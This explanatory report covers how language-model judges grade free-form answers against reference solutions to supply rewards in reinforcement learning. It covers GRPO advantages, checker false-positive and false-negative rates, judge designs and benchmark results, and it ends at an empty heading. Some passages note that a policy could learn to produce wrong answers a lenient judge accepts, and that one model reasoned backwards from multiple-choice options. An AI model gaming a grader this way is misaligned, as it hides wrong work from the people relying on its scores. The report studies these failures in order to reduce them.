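# Grading free-form answers against a reference solution in reinforcement learning

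## Why a reference answer needs a judge

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a score, called the reward, and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for example by running a test suite on a piece of code. But most answers in medicine, law or economics are free text, and no program can tell in general whether two passages mean the same thing. If a reference solution exists, a second language model can compare each answer with it, and the verdict can serve as the reward.

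The policy is the model being trained, and the reference answer is the stored solution. The judge is a second model that compares the policy's answer with the reference answer. A rule checker is a program that makes the same comparison using string, numeric or symbolic rules. Researchers call training against a checkable answer reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Giving the judge a reference solution began as a way to evaluate models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named it reference-guided grading in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In their test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 marked a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. By the end of 2024 the method was also being used in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that decides whether a response matches a free-form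 reference.

### The training loop

In each round the policy samples several answers to one question. The checker or judge compares each answer with the reference and returns a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then updates the policy to make answers with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needed an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the average of the group as the expectation. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

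A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer, and a negative one lowers it.

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. A correct answer's advantage would be +2.65 if it were the only one, but only +0.38 if seven were correct. A success on a hard question therefore moves the policy much more than a success on an easy one. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal.

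GRPO also applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so it rewards the reasoning before a correct final answer whether that reasoning is good or bad. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

### False positives and false negatives

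A false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found one in a checker that tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. It rejected off-by-one answers whenever the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every one it could read when the reference was 10,000 or more.

A false negative is a correct answer that gets no reward. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question about the work done in pushing a box. The reference answer was "4.9 J", the model answered "4.9 N·m", and the rule-based checker rejected it, although a joule is a newton-metre.

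If the checker rejects one of the two correct answers in the group of eight, the accepted one gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. If it rejects both, the group yields no signal. If it accepts both but also accepts one of the six wrong answers, all three get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones.

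The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the probability that a wrong answer earns the reward, and the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the probability that a correct answer does not. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Gupta and Joshi use this quantity, J, to describe how much signal remains. If a checker accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of all correct ones, J is 0.5, meaning half the signal of a perfect checker. The formula assumes that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers equally likely to be accepted, which is seldom true of real checkers. It also leaves out the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

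Studies of checkers often report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so it equals 1 − ρ⁻. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it depends on the policy as well as the checker. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones has a precision above 0.99 when nine in ten of the policy's answers are correct, but only about 0.69 when one in ten is correct.

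### Where rule checkers fail

On mathematics, rule checkers make few false positives and a fair number of false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model to questions from four maths training sets. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, and two people who checked a sample of 1,000 labels agreed with it closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Precision was at least 0.99 on every maths set. Recall was lower, and on a set of general-science questions it collapsed:

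| Rule checker | Recall, average of four maths sets | Recall, hardest maths set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

One of the rejected maths answers gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for choosing four things from n. Huang and colleagues also found that the checker's recall fell as the answering model got stronger, as a policy does during training. The questions that only strong models solve tend to have answers that rules handle badly.

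Rule-based checkers fail partly because they are badly programmed. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four common checker configurations, counting only the forms that each one is supposed to handle. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. It would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Another configuration never rejected a rewrite that it could read, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. These figures do not estimate recall in training, since a policy does not produce the rewrites in the same proportions as Xin did. They do show that "checked by rules" can describe very different rewards. Most of these faults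 are easy to fix, so on their own they are a reason to improve the program rather than to use a judge.

The stronger case for a judge comes from the answers real models write. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected on a large maths dataset. Two language models re-examined them and agreed that 38.5% were correct; a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. This figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false-negative rate. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was natural language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting. Tidying whitespace does not fix the natural-language cases.

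Xu and colleagues found that, at one point early in a training run on hard questions, the rule checker marked every answer in the group wrong for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% under the model-based labels. The 15% difference consists of questions that the policy had solved but learned nothing from because of the checker's errors.

Some developers keep a rule-based reward even when its recall is low. In *StudyBench* (2026), a test of Olympiad-level ability, rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers to sub-problems, and a judge accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. If the judge's verdicts are correct, the rules had a recall of under 30%. The developers still use only the rules as a training reward and keep the judge for scoring the benchmark, reasoning that answers the rules accept are almost certainly right. This choice is defensible if false positives do more damage than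 false negatives.

### Why free text makes this worse

Maths benchmarks make rule checkers look better than they are because the reference answers are very short. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that references average 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH, two standard datasets. In their own collection of school maths questions, the averages ranged from 34 to 54 words, and the references often included explanations or answers to several sub-questions. Only 60.3% of the maths questions, and 45.4% of college-level questions from dozens of subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could check.

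Rules are more likely to fail on longer answers. In another example from Ma and colleagues, the reference for a chemistry question is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the model answered in a full sentence that the partial pressure of ethanol is 30.0 torr and that of 1-propanol is 26.32 torr. To accept this answer, a program must extract the numbers, match them to the reference in the right order, and decide that 26.32 is close enough to 26.3. A programmer can code each of these steps, but the next question will need different code. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions by searching, lists further obstacles: paraphrase, several valid names for one person or place, and answers in another language.

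Loosening the rules does not help much. A checker could accept any answer that contains the reference as a substring, but then "it is certainly not mercury" matches "mercury", and a forty-word reference will almost never appear verbatim. It could instead reward vocabulary overlap with the reference, but when Su and colleagues tried this on their maths questions, the trained policy scored 41.7%, below the starting model's 43.4%. Training the same model with the substring rule raised its score to 57.2%.

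Even purely mathematical answers are hard to grade when they are more than a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studies answers such as equations, sets and matrices. Human reviewers settled 168 cases in which Math-Verify and a judge, OpenAI's o3, disagreed, and they found the judge right in 94.05% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often both were wrong.

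Training sets often avoid grading free text by leaving out questions that rules cannot check, but Xu and colleagues found that a policy trained on easily checked questions does poorly on the others. Another option is to use multiple-choice questions, since a program can always compare two letters. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of such questions, o3's score fell from 69.10 to 62.90, and that of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, fell from 69.33 to 55.58. Some drop is expected because open questions are harder, but the researchers also saw Qwen3-235B working backwards from the options. A policy rewarded for doing that is practising a different skill from answering the question directly.

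Developers give these reasons for using a judge. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes prompting a large model to score answers against a reference, to avoid the false negatives that occur when rules mark correct answers wrong. Other developers train a small model as the judge.

### What it means to match the reference

How well a judge can do depends on the task, because "matches the reference" means different things for different questions.

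Many questions have one correct answer that can be worded in many ways. An answer to such a question matches the reference if both state the same thing, given the question. For example, "45°" and "π/4" are equivalent when the question asks for an angle, but a judge given only the two strings has to guess whether they are. Nearly all the measurements above concern tasks of this kind.

Other questions have several correct answers that are not equivalent. If a question asks for a chemical element that is liquid at room temperature and the reference is "mercury", then "bromine" is correct but does not match. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that follows the reference it is given, so an ideal judge would reject bromine. This false negative comes from the data. A dataset can store every accepted answer, so that a response matches if it agrees with any of them.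 *SearchArt*'s rules include a test for set equality, which suits questions that ask for the complete list. Sometimes there are too many accepted answers to store, as when a question asks for a counterexample or for a program that does some job. The reference is then only one example, and the judge has to check whether the new answer meets the same conditions. That is close to solving the problem from scratch, and the reference helps much less.

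An essay or a medical consultation has no single correct answer. Two good essays on the same subject may share no sentence and reach opposite conclusions. Developers often use no reference for such tasks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a reward model that scores creative writing given only the question and the response, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes one, trained on human preferences, for queries without a reference. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns such tasks into multiple-choice questions. If a developer does supply a reference, it can serve as a standard of quality, so that a response matches if it is about as good. Or the developer can turn the points it makes into a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. For example, a doctor's reference reply might yield the points that the patient should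 stop a certain drug and come back within two days. A judge can check fairly reliably whether a response makes each point, but this doesn't show whether the list captures what makes a consultation good.

Papers use the term "non-verifiable" for different kinds of task. Many apply it to tasks with no ground truth, but *StructVRM* (2025) applies it to questions whose answers need a judgement of semantic or mathematical equivalence. This report groups those questions with tasks that have one correct answer in many wordings. A reported success on "non-verifiable" tasks may therefore concern essays or physics problems whose answers can be written in several ways.

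## How the judge is built and what it buys

### One grading call

The reference answer to the earlier physics question is "4.9 J", and the policy might write a page of working that ends in "4.9 N·m". Software first selects how much of that page the judge receives. Xu and colleagues have the policy put its final answer in a box, a formatting command that a program can find, and pass on only the contents. Su and colleagues set no format and pass on the last non-empty line. A judge can also be given the whole response.

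The software then inserts the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer into a prompt template that also contains the grading rules. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints its rules in full. The judge must treat the reference as always correct, ignore errors in the reasoning, accept different expressions of the same meaning, and require every part of a multi-part answer to be right. Su and colleagues add that an unclear or ambiguous answer counts as wrong.

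The judge replies with a verdict. Su and colleagues ask it for YES or NO. Liu and colleagues ask for A (correct), B (incorrect) or C (invalid), where C covers refusals and responses that break off or repeat endlessly. Some judges write out a comparison before the verdict. Xu and colleagues trained a version of their judge that did this, but it slowed training so much that they used the version without the comparison instead.

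Finally, code converts the verdict into a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for anything else, so "4.9 N·m" earns 1 if the judge accepts it.

Leaving the question out shortens the judge's prompt, but then the judge can only check whether two answers are equal, which is not always what the question requires. Liu and colleagues collected cases that judges got wrong, and in many of them the correct grade depends on the question. If the question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified one is wrong even though it equals the reference. If the reference lists several answers, the judge needs the question to tell whether one is enough.

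Leaving out the reasoning cuts more text, since the working is usually much longer than the answer, but it means a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. It can also produce false negatives. Liu and colleagues count a response as correct if it answers every sub-question somewhere in the working, even if it never gathers the answers at the end. A judge that sees only the last line would reject such a response. Su and colleagues give the judge only the last line, although many of their maths references cover several sub-questions, so they probably reject some correct answers.

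### Judge designs

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a grading prompt. Meta's Principia project, which Aggarwal and colleagues describe, uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The drawback is the compute it requires. In most of the Principia runs, each training step produced 32 answers to each of 256 questions, so the judge had to grade 8,192 answers before the next policy update.

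Several groups have therefore trained small models solely for grading. Ma and colleagues, who built General-Reasoner, made General-Verifier, a generative judge with 1.5 billion parameters that writes its assessment as text. xVerify is a family of judges trained to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, the smallest with half a billion parameters. These judges work as classifiers, returning only a label.

To build CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models and kept only the hard cases, those on which three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 did not all give the same verdict. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each of these cases under several prompts, and the cases on which its verdicts agreed became training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the others and explained their decisions. The researchers used these explanations to list typical errors, and DeepSeek-V3 generated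 24,294 training examples of them. Another 18,118 examples taught the judge to recognise rewritten formulas. Together, these two sets of examples raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version from 84.0% to 87.5% on VerifierBench, a test that the researchers built from the human-labelled cases.

These designs rank differently depending on the test. The table shows each judge's accuracy on VerifierBench and on the 168 answers from the Principia project where Math-Verify and o3 disagreed.

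| Judge | Type | VerifierBench | Disputed Principia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted | – | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompted | 73.3% | 93.5% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Trained | – | 82.7% |
| xVerify, 8B | Trained | 80.8% | – |
| Su and colleagues, 7B | Trained | 78.5% | – |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | Trained | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | Trained | 90.8% | 91.7% |

CompassVerifier-7B beats Qwen3-14B by 14 points on VerifierBench but loses to it by 5 on the Principia test. VerifierBench covers many kinds of answer and comes from the same pipeline as CompassVerifier's training data, while the Principia cases are all mathematical objects such as equations and matrices. Liu and colleagues also prompted every model for an immediate verdict, which may have lowered the scores of general models that do better when they reason first. Both tests contain only cases that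 were difficult for some other grader, so neither measures the accuracy to expect in training.

A trained judge can also depend on the prompt it was trained with. Liu and colleagues tested xVerify and a judge from Su and colleagues with another benchmark's standard prompt, and neither judge followed the instructions. CompassVerifier, whose training data included many prompts, lost only one to three points of accuracy.

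Xu and colleagues keep the rule checker and call a small model, TinyV, only when the rules reject an answer. This targets the 38.5% of rejections they had found to be mistaken. They trained TinyV, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong.

The error rates of a hybrid follow from those of its parts. It rejects a correct answer only if both the rules and the model do, and it accepts a wrong one if either does:

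ρ⁻ = ρ⁻_rules × ρ⁻_model

ρ⁺ = ρ⁺_rules + (1 − ρ⁺_rules) × ρ⁺_model

The model's error rates here cover only the answers that the rules rejected. Suppose the rules reject 20% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, and the model rejects 10% of the correct answers it receives and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate falls from 20% to 2%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 6%, and J, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers, rises from 0.79 to 0.92. A hybrid of this kind can never lower the false-positive rate, because the model cannot overturn the rules' acceptances.

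In training, TinyV raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, while adding about 6% to the cost. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues chose its 250 questions because their answers are hard to grade. On the other three benchmarks, the policies trained with TinyV scored higher in four of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The training questions also favoured TinyV, since Xu and colleagues picked ones on which the rule checker had already rejected correct answers.

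### Training across subjects with a 7B judge

Su and colleagues wanted to use this kind of reward outside mathematics. They took 638,000 college exam questions, mostly in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, and removed the multiple-choice options, leaving the expert-written correct answer as the reference.

They first checked whether different judges agree when given such a reference. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o graded the same answers and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 on school maths and above 0.88 on the exam questions. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from Qwen made almost no difference, so the researchers used a single verdict after that. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy because two models can make the same mistake. The study did not compare the verdicts with human ones.

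A judge with 72 billion parameters takes a lot of compute to run. On the maths questions, a policy trained with the 72B judge scored 62.7%, while one trained with a 7B judge that had not been trained to judge scored 58.8%. The researchers therefore distilled the large judge into a small one, which means training the small model to reproduce the large one's verdicts. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with the 72B judge supplying the reward, then fine-tuned a 7B model on all 160,000 answers and verdicts from the run. Because the policy was improving throughout, this data covered the range of answers that a policy produces during training, including badly formatted ones. A policy trained with the distilled judge scored 62.5% on the maths questions.

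The researchers also tried a different way of turning the verdict into a reward. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so the judge's confidence in its verdict is available at no extra cost. Let c be the verdict, 1 for a match and 0 for no match, and let π(1) and π(0) be the probabilities that the judge gives to the two verdicts after reading the question, the reference and the last line of the answer. The reward is

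r = π(1) if c = 1

r = 1 − π(0) if c = 0

r = 0 if the judge writes anything else

If the judge gives 70% probability to a match and 30% to no match, the soft reward is 0.7 whichever verdict it writes. The soft reward is therefore close to the judge's probability that the answer matches, whereas the binary reward would be 1 or 0 depending on which verdict it samples.

The next table shows the policy's percentage score on the exam questions with each of three training algorithms. All three are related to GRPO and differ mainly in how they calculate the expected reward. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 15.0% before training.

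| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring rule | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 72B judge, binary | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B judge, soft | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| Distilled 7B judge, binary | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| Distilled 7B judge, soft | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

Every run with a judge scored higher than the substring rule under the same algorithm, and the distilled judge did about as well as its teacher. The soft reward helped less consistently. It added 1.9 to 3.9 points under REINFORCE and RLOO, but made no difference or lowered scores under REINFORCE++. On the maths questions, scores with soft and binary rewards were always within a point of each other. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge's maths verdicts have probabilities close to 1, so the two rewards are almost the same.

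The best policy scored 31.2%, beating Qwen2.5-72B by 8.6 points, though the larger model is ten times its size and had no training on these questions. Fine-tuning the 7B policy to output the reference answers, with no reasoning and no judge, brought it to 23.1%, above the larger model's 22.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what sort of answer the exam expects. Comparing the judge with the substring rule under the same algorithm better isolates the judge's effect, and the gain there is 7.0 points.

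The gap widened as the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000. The exam score rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the distilled judge, but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the substring rule. The substring rule is easy to satisfy, though, so it is an unusually weak baseline.

The study has no gold check, which would be an independent measure of correctness that is never used as a reward. Qwen2.5-72B computed all the final scores. It also supplied the reward in some runs and was the teacher model for the judge that supplied it in others. If a policy learned to produce wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepts, its score would go up.

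### When a more accurate judge helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether a more accurate judge produces a proportionally better policy by training the same small policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with six graders on a set of maths problems. They scored the resulting policies with Math-Verify on benchmarks whose answers are easy for rules to check, so no model judge graded the final answers. The second column gives each judge's accuracy on the maths part of VerifierBench, and the other columns give the policy's scores. All figures are percentages.

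| Source of reward | Judge's accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify | – | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Su and colleagues, 7B | 71.2 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.1 | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.1 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

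Replacing the rules with any of the judges made a much larger difference than the choice of judge did. CompassVerifier-32B is 31 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but the policy trained with it scored only about 2 points higher on each benchmark. The judge from Su and colleagues is 18 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks.

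The likely explanation is that VerifierBench consists of hard cases, while most answers in a training run are easy to grade, so grading the hard ones better changes few rewards. Qwen2.5-32B is at a particular disadvantage on this benchmark because it was one of the three models whose disagreements were used to select the cases.

The size of the gain over Math-Verify also depends on the training questions. Liu and colleagues removed all problems with integer answers, which rules grade best. Aggarwal and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two datasets: DeepScaleR, which consists largely of competition problems with numerical answers, and their own Principia Collection, in which every answer is a mathematical object. The untrained policy averaged 13.3% over all their benchmarks.

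| Source of reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| General-Verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

Replacing the rules with a very large judge gained less than 2 points on the numerical answers but more than 15 on the mathematical objects. On those objects, training with the smaller judge made the policy worse. GPT-OSS-120B had some advantage here, since it also wrote the Principia problems and their reference answers.

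General-Verifier's failure is surprising because it agreed with humans on 82.7% of the disputed answers. The precision and recall that Aggarwal and colleagues report imply that General-Verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 of the correct answers, but General-Verifier also accepted 14 wrong ones and GPT-OSS-120B only 2. This difference fits the idea that false positives caused the failure, although the researchers did not examine the failed run to confirm it. Judges can also accept responses that contain no answer, an error that this kind of test would not reveal.

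### What the reference itself adds

A strong judge may be able to tell whether an answer is right without seeing the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on 3,000 maths problems that rules cannot grade. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judges read its whole response. For one judge, they trained Qwen3-32B specifically to grade this policy. They sampled 16 of the policy's responses to each problem, had GPT-OSS-120B label them, and rewarded the judge for giving the same labels. The table shows the policy's average score on five maths competitions after training. Before training, it averaged 35.2%.

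| Judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 43.4% | 43.2% |

The reference helped only the smallest judge, which was the same model as the policy. A judge nearly twenty times the size of the policy can probably solve many of the problems itself. The result doesn't show that references are unnecessary when the policy is as capable as the judge, or when the answer depends on facts that the judge doesn't know.

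Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* that references can also help with tasks that have no single correct answer. Their judge reads an instruction and two responses and picks the better response. They tested 11 open-weight models as judges and measured how often they agreed with human annotators on five datasets, most of which cover general instruction-following. The reference was usually a response by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges.

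The judges' agreement with the annotators depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. They agreed 72.3% of the time with a standard prompt and no reference, and only 74.0% when the researchers added the reference without much guidance. Agreement rose to 79.1% with RefEval, a prompt the researchers wrote that presents the reference as an example of a successful response. It instructs the judge to check each response's facts against the reference, consider how closely the response matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. Some of this improvement comes from better instructions in general, since the researchers' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%. With a third prompt, the judge only had to pick the response more similar to the reference, and agreement was 77.7%.

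RefEval helped weak judges the most. Compared with the researchers' own reference-free prompt, it raised Mistral-7B's agreement from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

Shi and colleagues then used these judgements for training. They took 60,000 instructions, had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference response to each for about $40 in total, and fine-tuned two small models to imitate the references. Each model wrote five responses per instruction and acted as its own judge, comparing all ten pairs. The best and worst of the five were used for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the other. Unlike the training loop in the rest of this report, DPO here used a fixed set of responses collected in advance.

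The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT-4-class model compares each response with one from GPT-4.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
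| Then DPO, judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Most of the improvement over imitation came from DPO itself, and giving the judge the reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points. That was enough to match ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model that needs preference data. Ranking the responses by word overlap with the reference worked much less well, with scores of 56.4 and 52.1 for Llama-3-8B.

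The reference helped both models substantially on coding and maths instructions. On creative tasks, it still helped Llama-3-8B considerably but helped Qwen2.5-7B less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a reference is harder to use well on open-ended tasks, and that Qwen2.5-7B, which had less post-training, was less able to do so.

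## Wrong answers that the judge accepts

### Near matches

A near match is an answer that resembles the reference answer but differs in something that matters. Near matches are hard to grade because a judge has to overlook most differences and still catch the ones that change the meaning. The table gives an example of each common kind.

| What is wrong | Reference answer | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
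| Unit | 4.9 J | 4.9 kJ |
| Rounding | 26.3 torr | 26 torr |
| Missing condition | The contract is void if the buyer was a minor | The contract is void |
| Broader term | Propranolol | A beta blocker |
| Narrower term | Beta blockers | Propranolol |
| One part of two | 30.0 torr and 26.3 torr | 30.0 torr |
| Right topic, wrong claim | The central bank raised rates to slow inflation | The central bank cut rates to slow inflation |

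Whether some of these are wrong depends on the question. "26 torr" is fine if the question asks for a whole number, and "a beta blocker" is fine if it asks for a class of drug.

Two answers mean the same thing only if each follows from the other, so a judge that checks only one direction will accept some wrong answers that are close to the reference. "A beta blocker" follows from "propranolol", and "30.0 torr" follows from the two-part reference, so a judge that only checks whether the reference supports the answer will accept both. An answer that leaves out its condition has the opposite fault, because it claims more than the reference supports. A judge that checks for contradictions will catch the wrong unit and the wrong claim, but it may accept the answers in the other rows.

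A judge asked whether two texts agree tends to favor yes, probably for several reasons. Most of the text does agree, as in the last row of the table, where seven of the eight words are the same. The grading rules also favor yes, because they exist largely to prevent false negatives. Under these rules, the judge has to accept other wordings, formats and notations, and work out for itself which differences matter. The prompt also places the question next to its correct answer, so the judge may respond to how well those two fit together and give too little weight to what the policy wrote.

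### How often judges accept wrong answers

Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. J, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers, is therefore 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule checker.

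Suppose a judge with these error rates grades a group of eight answers, two of which are correct. On average it accepts 1.7 of the correct answers and 2.0 of the six wrong ones, so more than half of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training can still favour correct answers, because each correct answer is more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges are generally biased towards accepting answers. An exception was AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

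Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built two larger tests of judges that see a reference. (VerifyBench is separate from Liu and colleagues' VerifierBench.) They collected reasoning questions from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them. The answers were numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections or short texts. At least two people graded each answer considered for the test. The final VerifyBench has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so random guessing scores about 50%.

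For the second test, VerifyBench-Hard, 18 models produced about 1.45 million answers, and five strong judges graded them. Yan and colleagues kept cases in which two judges disagreed with the other three, took a sample, and had people grade it. Of the 1,000 answers in the final set, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The third column gives the score on VerifyBench when the judge did not see the reference.

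| Judge | VerifyBench | Without reference | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9 | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4 | 77.3 | 62.4 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 91.8 | – | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 | 51.5 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | – | 76.0 |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The judges did between 8 and 19 points worse without the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues found a smaller effect in training, where a prompted Qwen3-32B produced about as good a policy without the reference as with it. They used only maths problems, whereas 45% of VerifyBench is general or logical reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

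On the hard set, Qwen3-32B barely beats a judge that rejects everything, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B do worse. All three are at a disadvantage because they were among the five judges whose disagreements selected the cases. Llama-3.3-70B got 453 cases wrong, but only 291 answers in the set are correct, so it accepted at least 162 wrong answers if all of its replies were readable verdicts.

Yan and colleagues attribute the large share of wrong answers in the hard set to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers. Their selection method gives this some support. An answer entered the set only if two or three of the five judges graded it incorrectly, so the set contains more than twice as many wrong answers that these judges accepted as correct answers that they rejected. But that ratio also depends on how many of the original 1.45 million answers were wrong, which the researchers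 do not report. If most were wrong, unbiased judges could have produced the same imbalance.

Yan and colleagues also looked at which types of answer cause the most errors. GPT-4o graded 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations. On short texts, its accuracy was 93.3% when the answer was a specific string and 85.3% when it had to compare meanings. Near matches are easy to produce for the types with lower accuracy. Yet many of the errors they examined were false negatives, such as rejecting the right values because they came in a different order, or rejecting an expression because it was not simplified. A judge that cannot tell whether a difference matters will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and a stricter prompt would mostly replace false positives with false negatives.

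These error rates are high enough to affect training. Yan and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with judges of different quality. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results as a rough threshold: judges that scored 81% or less on VerifyBench left the policy worse than it started, and judges that scored 92% or more improved it.

### Answers with no content

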